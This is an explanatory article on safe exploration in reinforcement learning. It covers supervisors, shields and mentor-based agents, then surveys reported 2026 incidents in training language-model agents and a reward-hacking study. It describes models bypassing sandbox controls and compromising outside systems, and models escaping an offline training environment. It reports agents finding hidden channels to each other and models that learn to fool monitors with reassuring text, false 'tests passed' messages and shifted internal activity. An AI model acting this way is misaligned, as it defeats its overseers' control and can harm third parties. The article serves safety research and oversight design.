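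A supervisor can guarantee safety only if, at every dangerous attempt, it detects the danger, has enough time to act, and has a safe fallback action. If a robot is moving at 2 metres per second, a person who takes half a second to react adds 1 metre to its stopping distance, while a program that reacts in a twentieth of a second adds 10 centimetres. If the supervisor detects 99.9% of dangers, reacts in time to 99.9% of those, and then has a fallback that works 99.9% of the time, interruption succeeds in 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of dangerous attempts. Over a thousand such attempts, the chance of at least one accident is 95%.

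### How rare misses add up

If a supervisor misses a fraction p of dangerous attempts, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Miss rate | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 attempts, the supervisor can therefore miss only about one in a million. The formula holds even if misses aren't independent, as long as p is the chance of a miss given that none has happened yet. Plaut and colleagues use the same rule of probability when they write an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as a product of its chances at each step.

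Such a low miss rate is also hard to demonstrate. For 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the designers would need to see about three million dangerous attempts without a miss. The rate would have to stay the same throughout training. In Road Runner it didn't, because the agent found a situation that the blocker misjudged and kept returning to it.

A fence does not protect the robot from an overlooked hazard inside it. Suppose the fenced floor contains a weak grating over a pit, and nobody has noticed it. At each step, the exploring robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of driving onto the grating. Because the robot can explore freely inside the fence, nothing will stop it, and the chance that it falls in is 9.5% over 10,000 steps and over 99.9% over a million.

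However, the pit may not exist. If there is a 2% chance that the designers overlooked such a hazard, the risk from it can't exceed 2%, however long the robot trains. If a supervisor misses a constant fraction of dangerous attempts, the risk approaches 100% as those attempts accumulate. The safety a wall can guarantee therefore depends mainly on how well the designers inspected the building, while with a supervisor it depends on how many dangerous attempts the robot makes.

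### Combining safeguards

If two safeguards each miss one attempt in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same attempt only once in a million. Using both instead of one lowers the chance of an accident over 10,000 attempts from almost 100% to about 1%.

Now suppose a person and a camera-based filter both watch the stairs, and both miss dangers only in poor light. The light is poor for 1% of attempts, and each safeguard misses 10% of those. Each still has an overall miss rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But the chance that both miss the same attempt is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than the result of multiplying their overall miss rates. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one accident is 63%.

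One person's mistake can also make several safeguards fail. A blocker that learned from one person's labels will tend to repeat that person's mistakes, so it adds little protection when the same person is also the supervisor. If one engineer surveys the building, places the walls and briefs the supervisor, a pit missing from the survey may have no wall around it, and the supervisor may not know to watch for it. Having a second engineer survey the building without seeing the first survey would make the failures less correlated.

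### How a program computes a shield

A shield's guarantee is a mathematical proof about a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how their software, TempestPy, computes one:

1. The designers write a model of the environment as a Markov decision process. They keep only the details that matter for safety, such as the robot's position but not the colour of the box it carries.
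2. They specify a safety rule, such as "don't reach the stairs in the next 15 steps", and the highest risk they will accept.
3. For every action in every state, the program calculates the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible.
4. The program classifies an action as safe if its risk doesn't exceed the limit.
5. While the agent is running, the shield looks up its current state. A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and a *post-shield* replaces an unsafe choice with a fallback action.

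The risk in step 3 is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, h is the number of steps the rule covers, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest achievable probability of an accident in the remaining steps.

Suppose the floor near the stairs is slippery. When the robot drives towards the edge, it moves one square closer. When it backs away, it moves one square back 90% of the time but slides one square closer the other 10%. The designers set a limit of 5% over three steps.

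| Distance from the edge | Risk of driving towards it | Risk of backing away | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third square | 1% | 0.1% | Both |
| Second square | 10% | 1% | Backing away |
| Last square | 100% | 10.9% | Backing away |

For example, a robot that backs away from the second square has a 10% chance of sliding to the last one. From there, the safer action still has a 10% chance of sending it over the edge, so the total risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. On the last square, neither action meets the limit, and the shield allows the less dangerous one.

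If the model is correct, the calculation proves that after any action marked as safe, the robot can keep its risk over those three steps within 5%. It doesn't prove that the risk over the whole of training stays below 5%, because the shield ignores risks the robot has already taken. A robot that repeatedly drives from the third square to the second and backs away again always obeys the shield, but it has about a 1.1% chance of falling on each round trip, or 67% after a hundred trips.

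A limit of zero over all future steps would remove this problem and bring the shield close to the perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem, but no action on this floor would meet that limit. Designers who don't trust their probabilities can have TempestPy assume the worst outcome at every step, so that the guarantee holds however the modelled environment behaves. In the example, the robot would then slide whenever it tried to back away, and every action within three squares of the edge would have a risk of 100%.

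### Getting the model right

The proof applies to the real building only if the model matches it. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds. For other environments, they say the remaining requirement is to write the model, which they acknowledge can take considerable effort. The designers must also supply a function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model. If a camera places the robot on the third square when it is really on the second, the shield will allow it to drive forward at a risk of 10% instead of 1%.

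Another approach is to learn part of the model during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, the program counts how often each action leads to each next state, estimates the probabilities and updates the shield.

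Some of their estimates are ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the robot has slid towards the edge in 10 out of 100 attempts to back away. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result that the method uses, puts the true probability of sliding between 0 and about 24% with 95% confidence. If the robot slides in 1,000 out of 10,000 attempts, the range narrows to between 8.6% and 11.4%. Each range has to be wider to give 95% confidence in every probability in the model at once.

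The designers must then decide how the shield should treat this uncertainty. If an action has a risk of between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower one and allows it. A robust shield may block so much that the agent can't collect the data needed to narrow the ranges. An optimistic shield lets the agent explore more, but its mistakes are most likely early in training, when the ranges are widest.

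Brorholt and colleagues consider it much more realistic to know the possible transitions than their exact probabilities. But learning the probabilities by counting doesn't protect the robot from a hazard the designers overlooked, because counting won't add a missing pit to their map of possible transitions.

### Why exploring everything is fatal

So far, every guarantee has depended on something the designers knew in advance. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that can't rule out any environment a computer could simulate. They call it *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected reward approaches the best it could still get from its current situation.

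They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions a few times and then never again.
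2. There is another possible environment that behaves exactly like the real one, except that trying the sequence once more would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes that last attempt.
4. In the other environment, it therefore misses the best possible future every time it could have tried the sequence, and so isn't asymptotically optimal.
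5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every such sequence whenever the opportunity keeps coming up.
6. If one of these sequences has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

With ε = 0.01, an agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. The argument applies to any exploration method, however clever. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test whether it could fly by jumping from high enough, which one of the three researchers recalls wondering about himself as a child but never tested.

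The theorem doesn't specify how soon this happens, and it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't aim to be optimal in every possible environment. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always earn 0.5 by taking one action. A second action earns nothing until an unknown date and 1 after that, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that this action will ever yield a reward falls to 1 in 103. At a discount factor of 0.9, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, which is less than the certain 0.5, so the agent is right to stop exploring. It may miss a larger reward, but it avoids the endless risk-taking that the theorem describes.

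Hazard removal deliberately incapacitates the agent in a limited way, because a robot behind a sound wall cannot destroy itself on the stairs. A warehouse robot loses very little as a result, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of capacity if it could not reach any state in which it is destroyed.

### Learning from a mentor

An agent can avoid some of these experiments by asking a mentor what to do. The mentor only needs to know a safe way to act, whereas a supervisor needs to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may never carry out certain dangerous sequences of actions because they are complex and unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if an agent began one.

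In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019), the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor do so there. The agent can approach optimal performance if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one, even if the mentor isn't good at the task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* notes that the environment must have a finite number of states, that the agent must start with a finite list of possible environments, and that the bound on lost reward grows in proportion to the number of states. This seriously limits the method for a robot with a camera, which never receives exactly the same picture twice.

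Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, doesn't need a finite number of states. It is more likely to hand control to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. They proved that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved a similar performance result for an agent that takes a pessimistic view of what its environment might be like, but they didn't show how quickly it catches up with its mentor.

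*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this approach and provides a rate. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L. After consistently high rewards, the agent has, by its own estimate, little to gain and much to lose from trying anything unfamiliar. With L = 1,000, a plan with a 1% chance of receiving −L forever has an expected value of at most 0.99 − 10, or about −9. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, and also at random moments so the agent can learn from the mentor.

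By one measure, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any positive ε, where T is the total number of steps. This is a shrinking share of T, so in the long run the agent matches or outperforms its mentors almost all the time. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own policy won't cause a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has, so it will never cause a dangerous event of that kind if the mentors never do. These guarantees apply to a theoretical ideal agent, whose beliefs must give some probability to the true environment.

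The mentor's workload also shrinks slowly. The proof uses a schedule in which the program hands control to the mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period that lengthens as training continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor would still control the agent about 70% of the time after a million steps, and 26% after a billion. At five steps a second, a billion steps take more than six years.

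Plaut and colleagues first show what happens when an agent asks its mentor for help too rarely. For example, a corridor might have 10,000 sections, each with one safe side, left or right. Knowing the safe side of one section reveals nothing about the others. Each step on the wrong side carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that guesses will be wrong about half the time, so it has only about a 4 in a million chance of surviving a million steps. Under their general theorem, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the worst case unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

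They then prove a positive result under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and the mentor's advice must carry over between similar situations. The second assumption means that following advice the mentor gave in another situation increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is now a constant. The agent follows what it has learned so far if the mentor has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks for help.

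The agent's added chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the bound falls to 1% after 10¹⁰ steps when n = 2, but only after 10⁴² when n = 10. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent might do much better, but they offer little assurance for a robot whose observations have dozens of dimensions.

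*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If we again ignore constants, the agent asks questions at 10% of the first million steps when n = 2, 53% when n = 10 and 93% when n = 100. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce these figures considerably. The method also needs a perfect measure of distance between situations. This amounts to perfectly detecting anything unfamiliar, which remains a major open problem.

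### When the human supervisor fails

The theorems assume that a mentor responds whenever the agent asks, but real supervisors can be present without paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. A human operator was in the car to take over but was distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip.

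Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, use the case to examine safe exploration outside the laboratory. They report that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did, and that it gave the official cause as the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had an operator watching the car and managers who could check on the operator, but neither safeguard worked.

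Raji and Dobbe also discuss a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a truck ahead and did not brake. The driver could have overridden the system but took no action. They report that the board named overreliance on automation among the main causes, and found that the car's method of monitoring the driver's hands on the wheel did not ensure that the driver was paying attention.

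These cases give reason to doubt that the failures of combined safeguards are independent. A car that drives well for hundreds of hours gives its driver less reason to keep watching, so the driver may be least attentive when the software makes a rare mistake. If a company uses a short test to measure how often alert drivers miss a danger, it can't safely multiply that rate by the software's failure rate to predict accidents on long trips.

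### Stopping is itself a skill

Even an attentive supervisor can cause harm with the wrong fallback action. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause a collision, and a robot arm that goes limp may drop whatever it is holding.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied this problem in robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They tested policies trained with other researchers' methods not to perform a certain task, giving them control of simulated robots already partway through it. Several policies that did not turn on a stove when they started from the beginning turned it on in every trial when they took over halfway. Others left a task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

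The table gives averages over three groups of tasks. An incident is a physical accident such as a dropped object.

| Policy after takeover | Completed the forbidden task | Had an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained with GradDiff | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Trained to return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained with SAFI | 1.3% | 0% |

GradDiff trains a policy away from forbidden actions while preserving its other skills. It prevented most completions of forbidden tasks but more than doubled the rate of incidents, so counting only completed tasks would have made the policy seem safer.

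SAFI, the method Liu and colleagues propose, teaches the robot to keep its arm still and leave the gripper as it is instead of performing the forbidden task. It takes recordings of that task and replaces every action with this response. The policy learns the response together with the original actions for permitted tasks. In two of the groups, it still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of permitted tasks. When the researchers left permitted tasks out of the training, it completed none of them.

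How cautious a supervisor should be also depends on the incident rates. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari games, a needless block wasted only a little time. But if a fallback action causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, there is a 63% chance of at least one accident in 10,000 needless interruptions. A supervisor who steps in more often may therefore cause some accidents while preventing others.

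SAFI doesn't determine which fallback is right for a given task. Before training, Liu and colleagues tested whether holding still would stop the task without an accident, and they used SAFI only on tasks where it did. A robot carrying a leaking container of solvent, for example, would need to learn a different fallback.

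## Evidence from the training of language-model agents

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that act through software tools, and in 2026 some of these models reached computers they were not supposed to access. The companies paused training, strengthened the barriers around it and built faster ways to stop it. Their accounts describe hazard removal and interruption on a very large scale, but only smaller experiments have compared the two directly.

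### Reinforcement learning with tools

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it receives a task and some tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code. At each step it writes text, which may be a command to a tool. The state is everything written so far, including the tools' output, and the reward is usually a grade for the final result.

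Casey Chu, who helped develop OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that the developers give the model its tools and "lock it in a room, and it experiments". They don't tell it which tool to use when. The method needs only a way to grade the outcome, so OpenAI could train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) at once.

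These agents explore differently from a robot that makes a random move one time in ten. Chu's colleague Issa Fulford said that a model must already have a basic ability to complete tasks before reinforcement learning starts. The agent therefore tries mostly sensible commands. Typing random characters into a computer usually produces an error message, but a competent attempt to get round an obstacle may work.

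If the virtual machine is connected to the internet, such an attempt can affect someone else's computer. The training program can reset only its own machines at the end of each episode.

### The pauses in training

In July 2026, several OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The models were taking an internal test of their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, so this was not strictly a training accident. But OpenAI also trains models on its research infrastructure, and it treated the incident as a warning about both testing and training.

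OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff trained and tested smaller models. The company's second stated reason for slowing down was early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability.

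A pause of this kind doesn't necessarily leave computers idle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that when OpenAI restricted itself, computing power was moved rather than shut off.

OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers. It required stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) and designed the network so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and began using its own models to simulate attacks on the barriers. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them into the new environments.

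The other change was to the supervisor. Small classifiers now read a model's internal activity at every *token*, a word or piece of a word, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's commands, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern involves a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

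OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It estimates the overhead at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. As The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, OpenAI did not say how much of its work it monitors, so the overhead as a share of the company's total computing is unknown. If it monitored half, the overhead would be 10% of the total. Even with an automated supervisor, therefore, the total resources needed for supervision still grow with every step the agent takes.

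Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the more selective measure of pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This is closer to removing hazards than to interrupting the learner, because the rest of the training can continue without the dangerous tasks. Anthropic later began restricting internet access for its newest models, according to *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* in The New Indian Express.

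According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any incidents. This delay is therefore not evidence of a safety measure.

### The September run

OpenAI's new arrangements failed in two ways on 20 September. A research model in training found a gap in the barriers and reached a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

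The supervisor had noticed the danger, and the worst thing the agent reached was a chatbot in the company's account. But a supervisor who sees a danger and can't find a way to stop the agent offers little protection. An agent that issues one command every five seconds can issue 1,800 in two and a half hours.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous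 for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of capability.

### Training without the internet

In October OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models with no access to the live internet. The models still need to learn to browse and use applications, so the company built what it calls an offline world, a large collection of stored web pages and simulated services. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes in full a statement in which OpenAI said it had already removed live access before the September run, but the model had found a way out of the offline world.

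The offline world isolates the model from the live web and simulates it. As simulators usually do, it leaves out some consequences of the model's actions, because stored pages can't show how a live website or its owner would react to everything the model does.

OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses in the strengthened barriers. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading the monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape individual virtual machines and hidden ways to communicate with each other. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

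*Air-gapping* the computers, which means having no physical connection between them and the internet, would separate them more completely than restricting the connection, because the restrictions might fail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping would require research teams to work on site at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

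### Reasons for keeping several layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists sandboxing as one of four protections, alongside training models to behave as intended, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. OpenAI's main reason for not relying on the sandbox is the July incident, which in its view showed that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, according to IT之家.

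The tests by OpenAI's own agents support the same conclusion. A concrete wall doesn't get weaker as the robot learns, but a sandbox may, because it is software that may contain undiscovered flaws, and a model that improves at programming also improves at finding them. Hazard removal is attractive because it works no matter what the agent learns, but that guarantee is much weaker here. The engineers' preference for eliminating hazards over guarding against them still applies, but a sandbox on a connected network only guards against them.

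The sandbox no longer confines a model after training. OpenAI's employees may give the model access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal infrastructure, and customers use models that browse the live web. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, safeguards that block actions, and real-time monitoring.

Several layers of defense are much safer than one only if they tend to fail independently, and some of OpenAI's plans make that harder to assume. The company expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A monitor that resembles the model it watches may have the same blind spots.

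### How Control Room stops a job

In November OpenAI addressed the other failure of the September run with a system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises that it will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run, and its code requests an identification number from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
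2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The inference engine handles the refusal because research code varies between teams and changes constantly. A stop command that each job had to implement would be only as reliable as the worst-written job. The inference engines are fewer and more uniform. If Control Room breaks down, the engines refuse every request, so the agents stop instead of running unsupervised.

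The 35-second delay comes from caching. The system handles a huge number of requests, so instead of checking each one, it reuses the result of a recent permission check for a short time. A job may continue on an old permission until that result expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Even with no delay, the agent may have acted long before it is stopped, because the delay is measured from when Control Room receives the order. If a concern takes the full 30 minutes to produce an alert and staff take another 30 minutes to decide, an hour passes before the 35-second delay begins. An agent that issues a command every five seconds would send 720 commands in that hour and seven more during the delay. A thousand copies working on one job would send 720,000 and 7,000. Speeding up the decision would therefore help much more than speeding up the switch.

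Software can also shorten the wait for a person to stop a run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that at OpenAI another model watches every frontier model in training and can order a stop directly. Human teams are then needed mainly for uncertain cases. But a monitor that acts without waiting for a person will also stop some runs unnecessarily, and halting a training run is expensive.

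Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending a message or deleting a file on someone else's computer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may continue after losing its permission, though it gets no more output from the model. A program that the model has already written and started could presumably keep running too, unless something else stops it. Such a switch limits the damage after a first accident. Designers who won't accept even one accident need a supervisor that checks commands before the computer carries them out, as the blocker did in the Atari games.

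On the other hand, halting a language model in this way is usually harmless, whereas a robot that halts can drop a box or stop in fast traffic. Halting the model partway through a change to a live database might still cause harm.

### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Nearly everything publicly known about these measures comes from the companies that took them. Their accounts are good evidence of what they decided and when, and are fairly credible where they are embarrassing, as with the two and a half hours in September. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly discloses that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that none of the company's existing tests had captured, and that the company paused access to it.

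The accounts contain much less information about how well the safeguards work. CIOL observes that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, how often it has stopped a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The last figure is important because staff who receive many false alarms might begin to dismiss alarms too quickly. If a monitor checked a million tasks a day and raised a false top-priority alarm in one out of 10,000, staff would have 100 false alarms a day to investigate, each with a 30-minute limit.

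A company can also only report incidents it has detected. If a monitor recorded ten breaches last month and two this month, the models may have become safer, or they may have become better at avoiding the monitor. Similarly, OpenAI stated that the agents in its own attack tests found no route that was both easy to exploit and hidden from the monitors, but this doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or that these agents missed.

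Companies also have an interest in how readers interpret such statements. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI writes that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and argues for safety standards that would also bind its competitors. The disadvantage may well be real, but outsiders can't measure it. OpenAI adds that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so even the companies have little information about each other.

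The main limitation of these accounts is that they don't compare safeguards. OpenAI changed its sandboxes, monitors and training methods within a few months, so if incidents later fell, researchers couldn't tell which change had helped. To separate the effects, they have to train the same model several times and vary one safeguard at a time.

### A loophole in place of a stairwell

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies how to intervene during training when a model earns reward through a flaw in the task without doing what the designers intended. One instance of this *reward hacking* usually harms nobody, which makes it safe to study but means it isn't a hazard in the strict sense. The danger is in what the model learns from being rewarded for it. The paper cites Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment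 from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) as evidence that models which learn to cheat can become misaligned in broader ways.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks:

- In the coding task, the model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3.0 more for passing a set of tests. It could also replace the function that ran the tests, and so pass without solving the problem.
- In the medical task, a patient asked a question and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, but still earned 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong.
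- In the biography task, it earned reward for the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the quality of the writing. It could raise its score by adding many invented facts.

In some earlier studies, researchers had to prompt or pre-train a model to cheat before they could test a remedy. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the model discovered every loophole by itself. They compared three conditions, with ten training runs each: the loophole closed, which corresponds to hazard removal; the loophole open with no protection; and the loophole open with a monitor that flagged suspicious answers. An earlier post on the project, *Steering RL Training* (2025), also judged each intervention against a model trained without the loophole.

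The monitor was either a *probe* or a *judge*. A probe, like those OpenAI runs at every token, is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A judge is a second language model, usually larger, that reads the answer and scores how much it looks like cheating. In the simplest arrangement, the model lost 3.0 points for every flagged answer.

This arrangement mostly failed on the coding task. The model learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor, and in most runs with either monitor. Its real programming ability, measured with the loophole closed, ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Models trained without the loophole finished far ahead of both. Closing the loophole therefore helped the model learn to program as well as preventing it from cheating, because training does little to reward learning to program when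 a model can pass by cheating.

### When cheating pays

A monitor that makes mistakes may leave cheating profitable. Suppose it judges a proportion *a* of answers correctly, whether or not they cheat, and the model solves a proportion *s* of problems honestly. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

A better monitor catches more cheats, which lowers the first expression, and wrongly penalises fewer honest answers, which raises the second. Wong and colleagues calculated the rewards for a 90% accurate monitor and a model that solves 35% of problems. The other rows use the same calculation.

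| Monitor's accuracy | Cheating | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3.5 | 1.55 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Honesty earns more reward once the monitor's accuracy, *a*, exceeds 1 − s/2, which is 82.5% in this example. The threshold would be 90% for a model that solved 20% of problems and 75% for one that solved half.

The real monitors did worse than their accuracy before training would suggest. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that gave the correct answer except in a random 10% or 30% of cases. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. A real monitor repeats the same kind of mistake, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random mistakes don't.

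The models found those patterns. Models trained against the judge learned to surround their cheating with explanations and reassuring output. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and 29% with the judge. Some answers printed a message that all tests had passed. Models trained against the probe first found answers that it had always misclassified. Later they also changed their internal activity so that the probe gave a lower score to an answer it would once have flagged. The Road Runner agent also got past its blocker by finding cases that the blocker misclassified, but an agent can evade a supervisor by changing its internal activity only when the supervisor reads the agent's own network.

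Over three of the runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. After a drop of that size, a monitor that started out perfect would be right only 57% of the time, well below the accuracy at which honesty is the better strategy. Three other judges, not used in the training, lost between 30% and 34% of their accuracy on the same answers. Adding a second judge would therefore have given much less protection than if the two judges' errors had been independent.

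More capable judges were more robust during training, although all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of test problems after training under GLM 5.1, the most robust judge, compared with 12.7% under the original judge. Testing on a fixed set of examples is evidently a poor way to choose a monitor for a model that will adapt to it.

### Penalising or discarding

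A training program can also discard a flagged answer instead of penalising it, so that the model learns nothing from it. With the probe, this prevented the models from changing their internal activity to escape detection, presumably because avoiding the probe no longer spared them a penalty. But they still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start. If the program discards nine of ten cheating answers, the tenth still earns full reward and becomes more likely. With the judge, discarding flagged answers worked no better than penalising them.

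When companies halt a run and discard its data, they put less pressure on the model to hide from an internal detector than they would by penalizing the violation. But any violation that the monitor misses still counts as a success.

Changing the size of the penalty replaced one problem with another. With half the penalty, the model kept cheating despite occasional penalties. A stronger penalty suppressed cheating better but made the monitor a larger part of the reward. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty was doubled and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and those models gave only wrong answers in a way that kept the score low.

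A probe trained on examples of cheating from three earlier runs did much better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the probe in place, no model learned to cheat and no model's internal activity shifted. In seven new runs, the probe again suppressed cheating, but the models' internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the ordinary probe. This shift was a sign that the protection was weakening, which the amount of cheating alone did not show.

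### Changing the problems

Making the problems easier reduced cheating even without a monitor. On the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. On a set where it initially solved 49%, six of ten runs ended in cheating, and those six began cheating about 70 training steps later on average.

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps to explain this. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer an *advantage*:

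A = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

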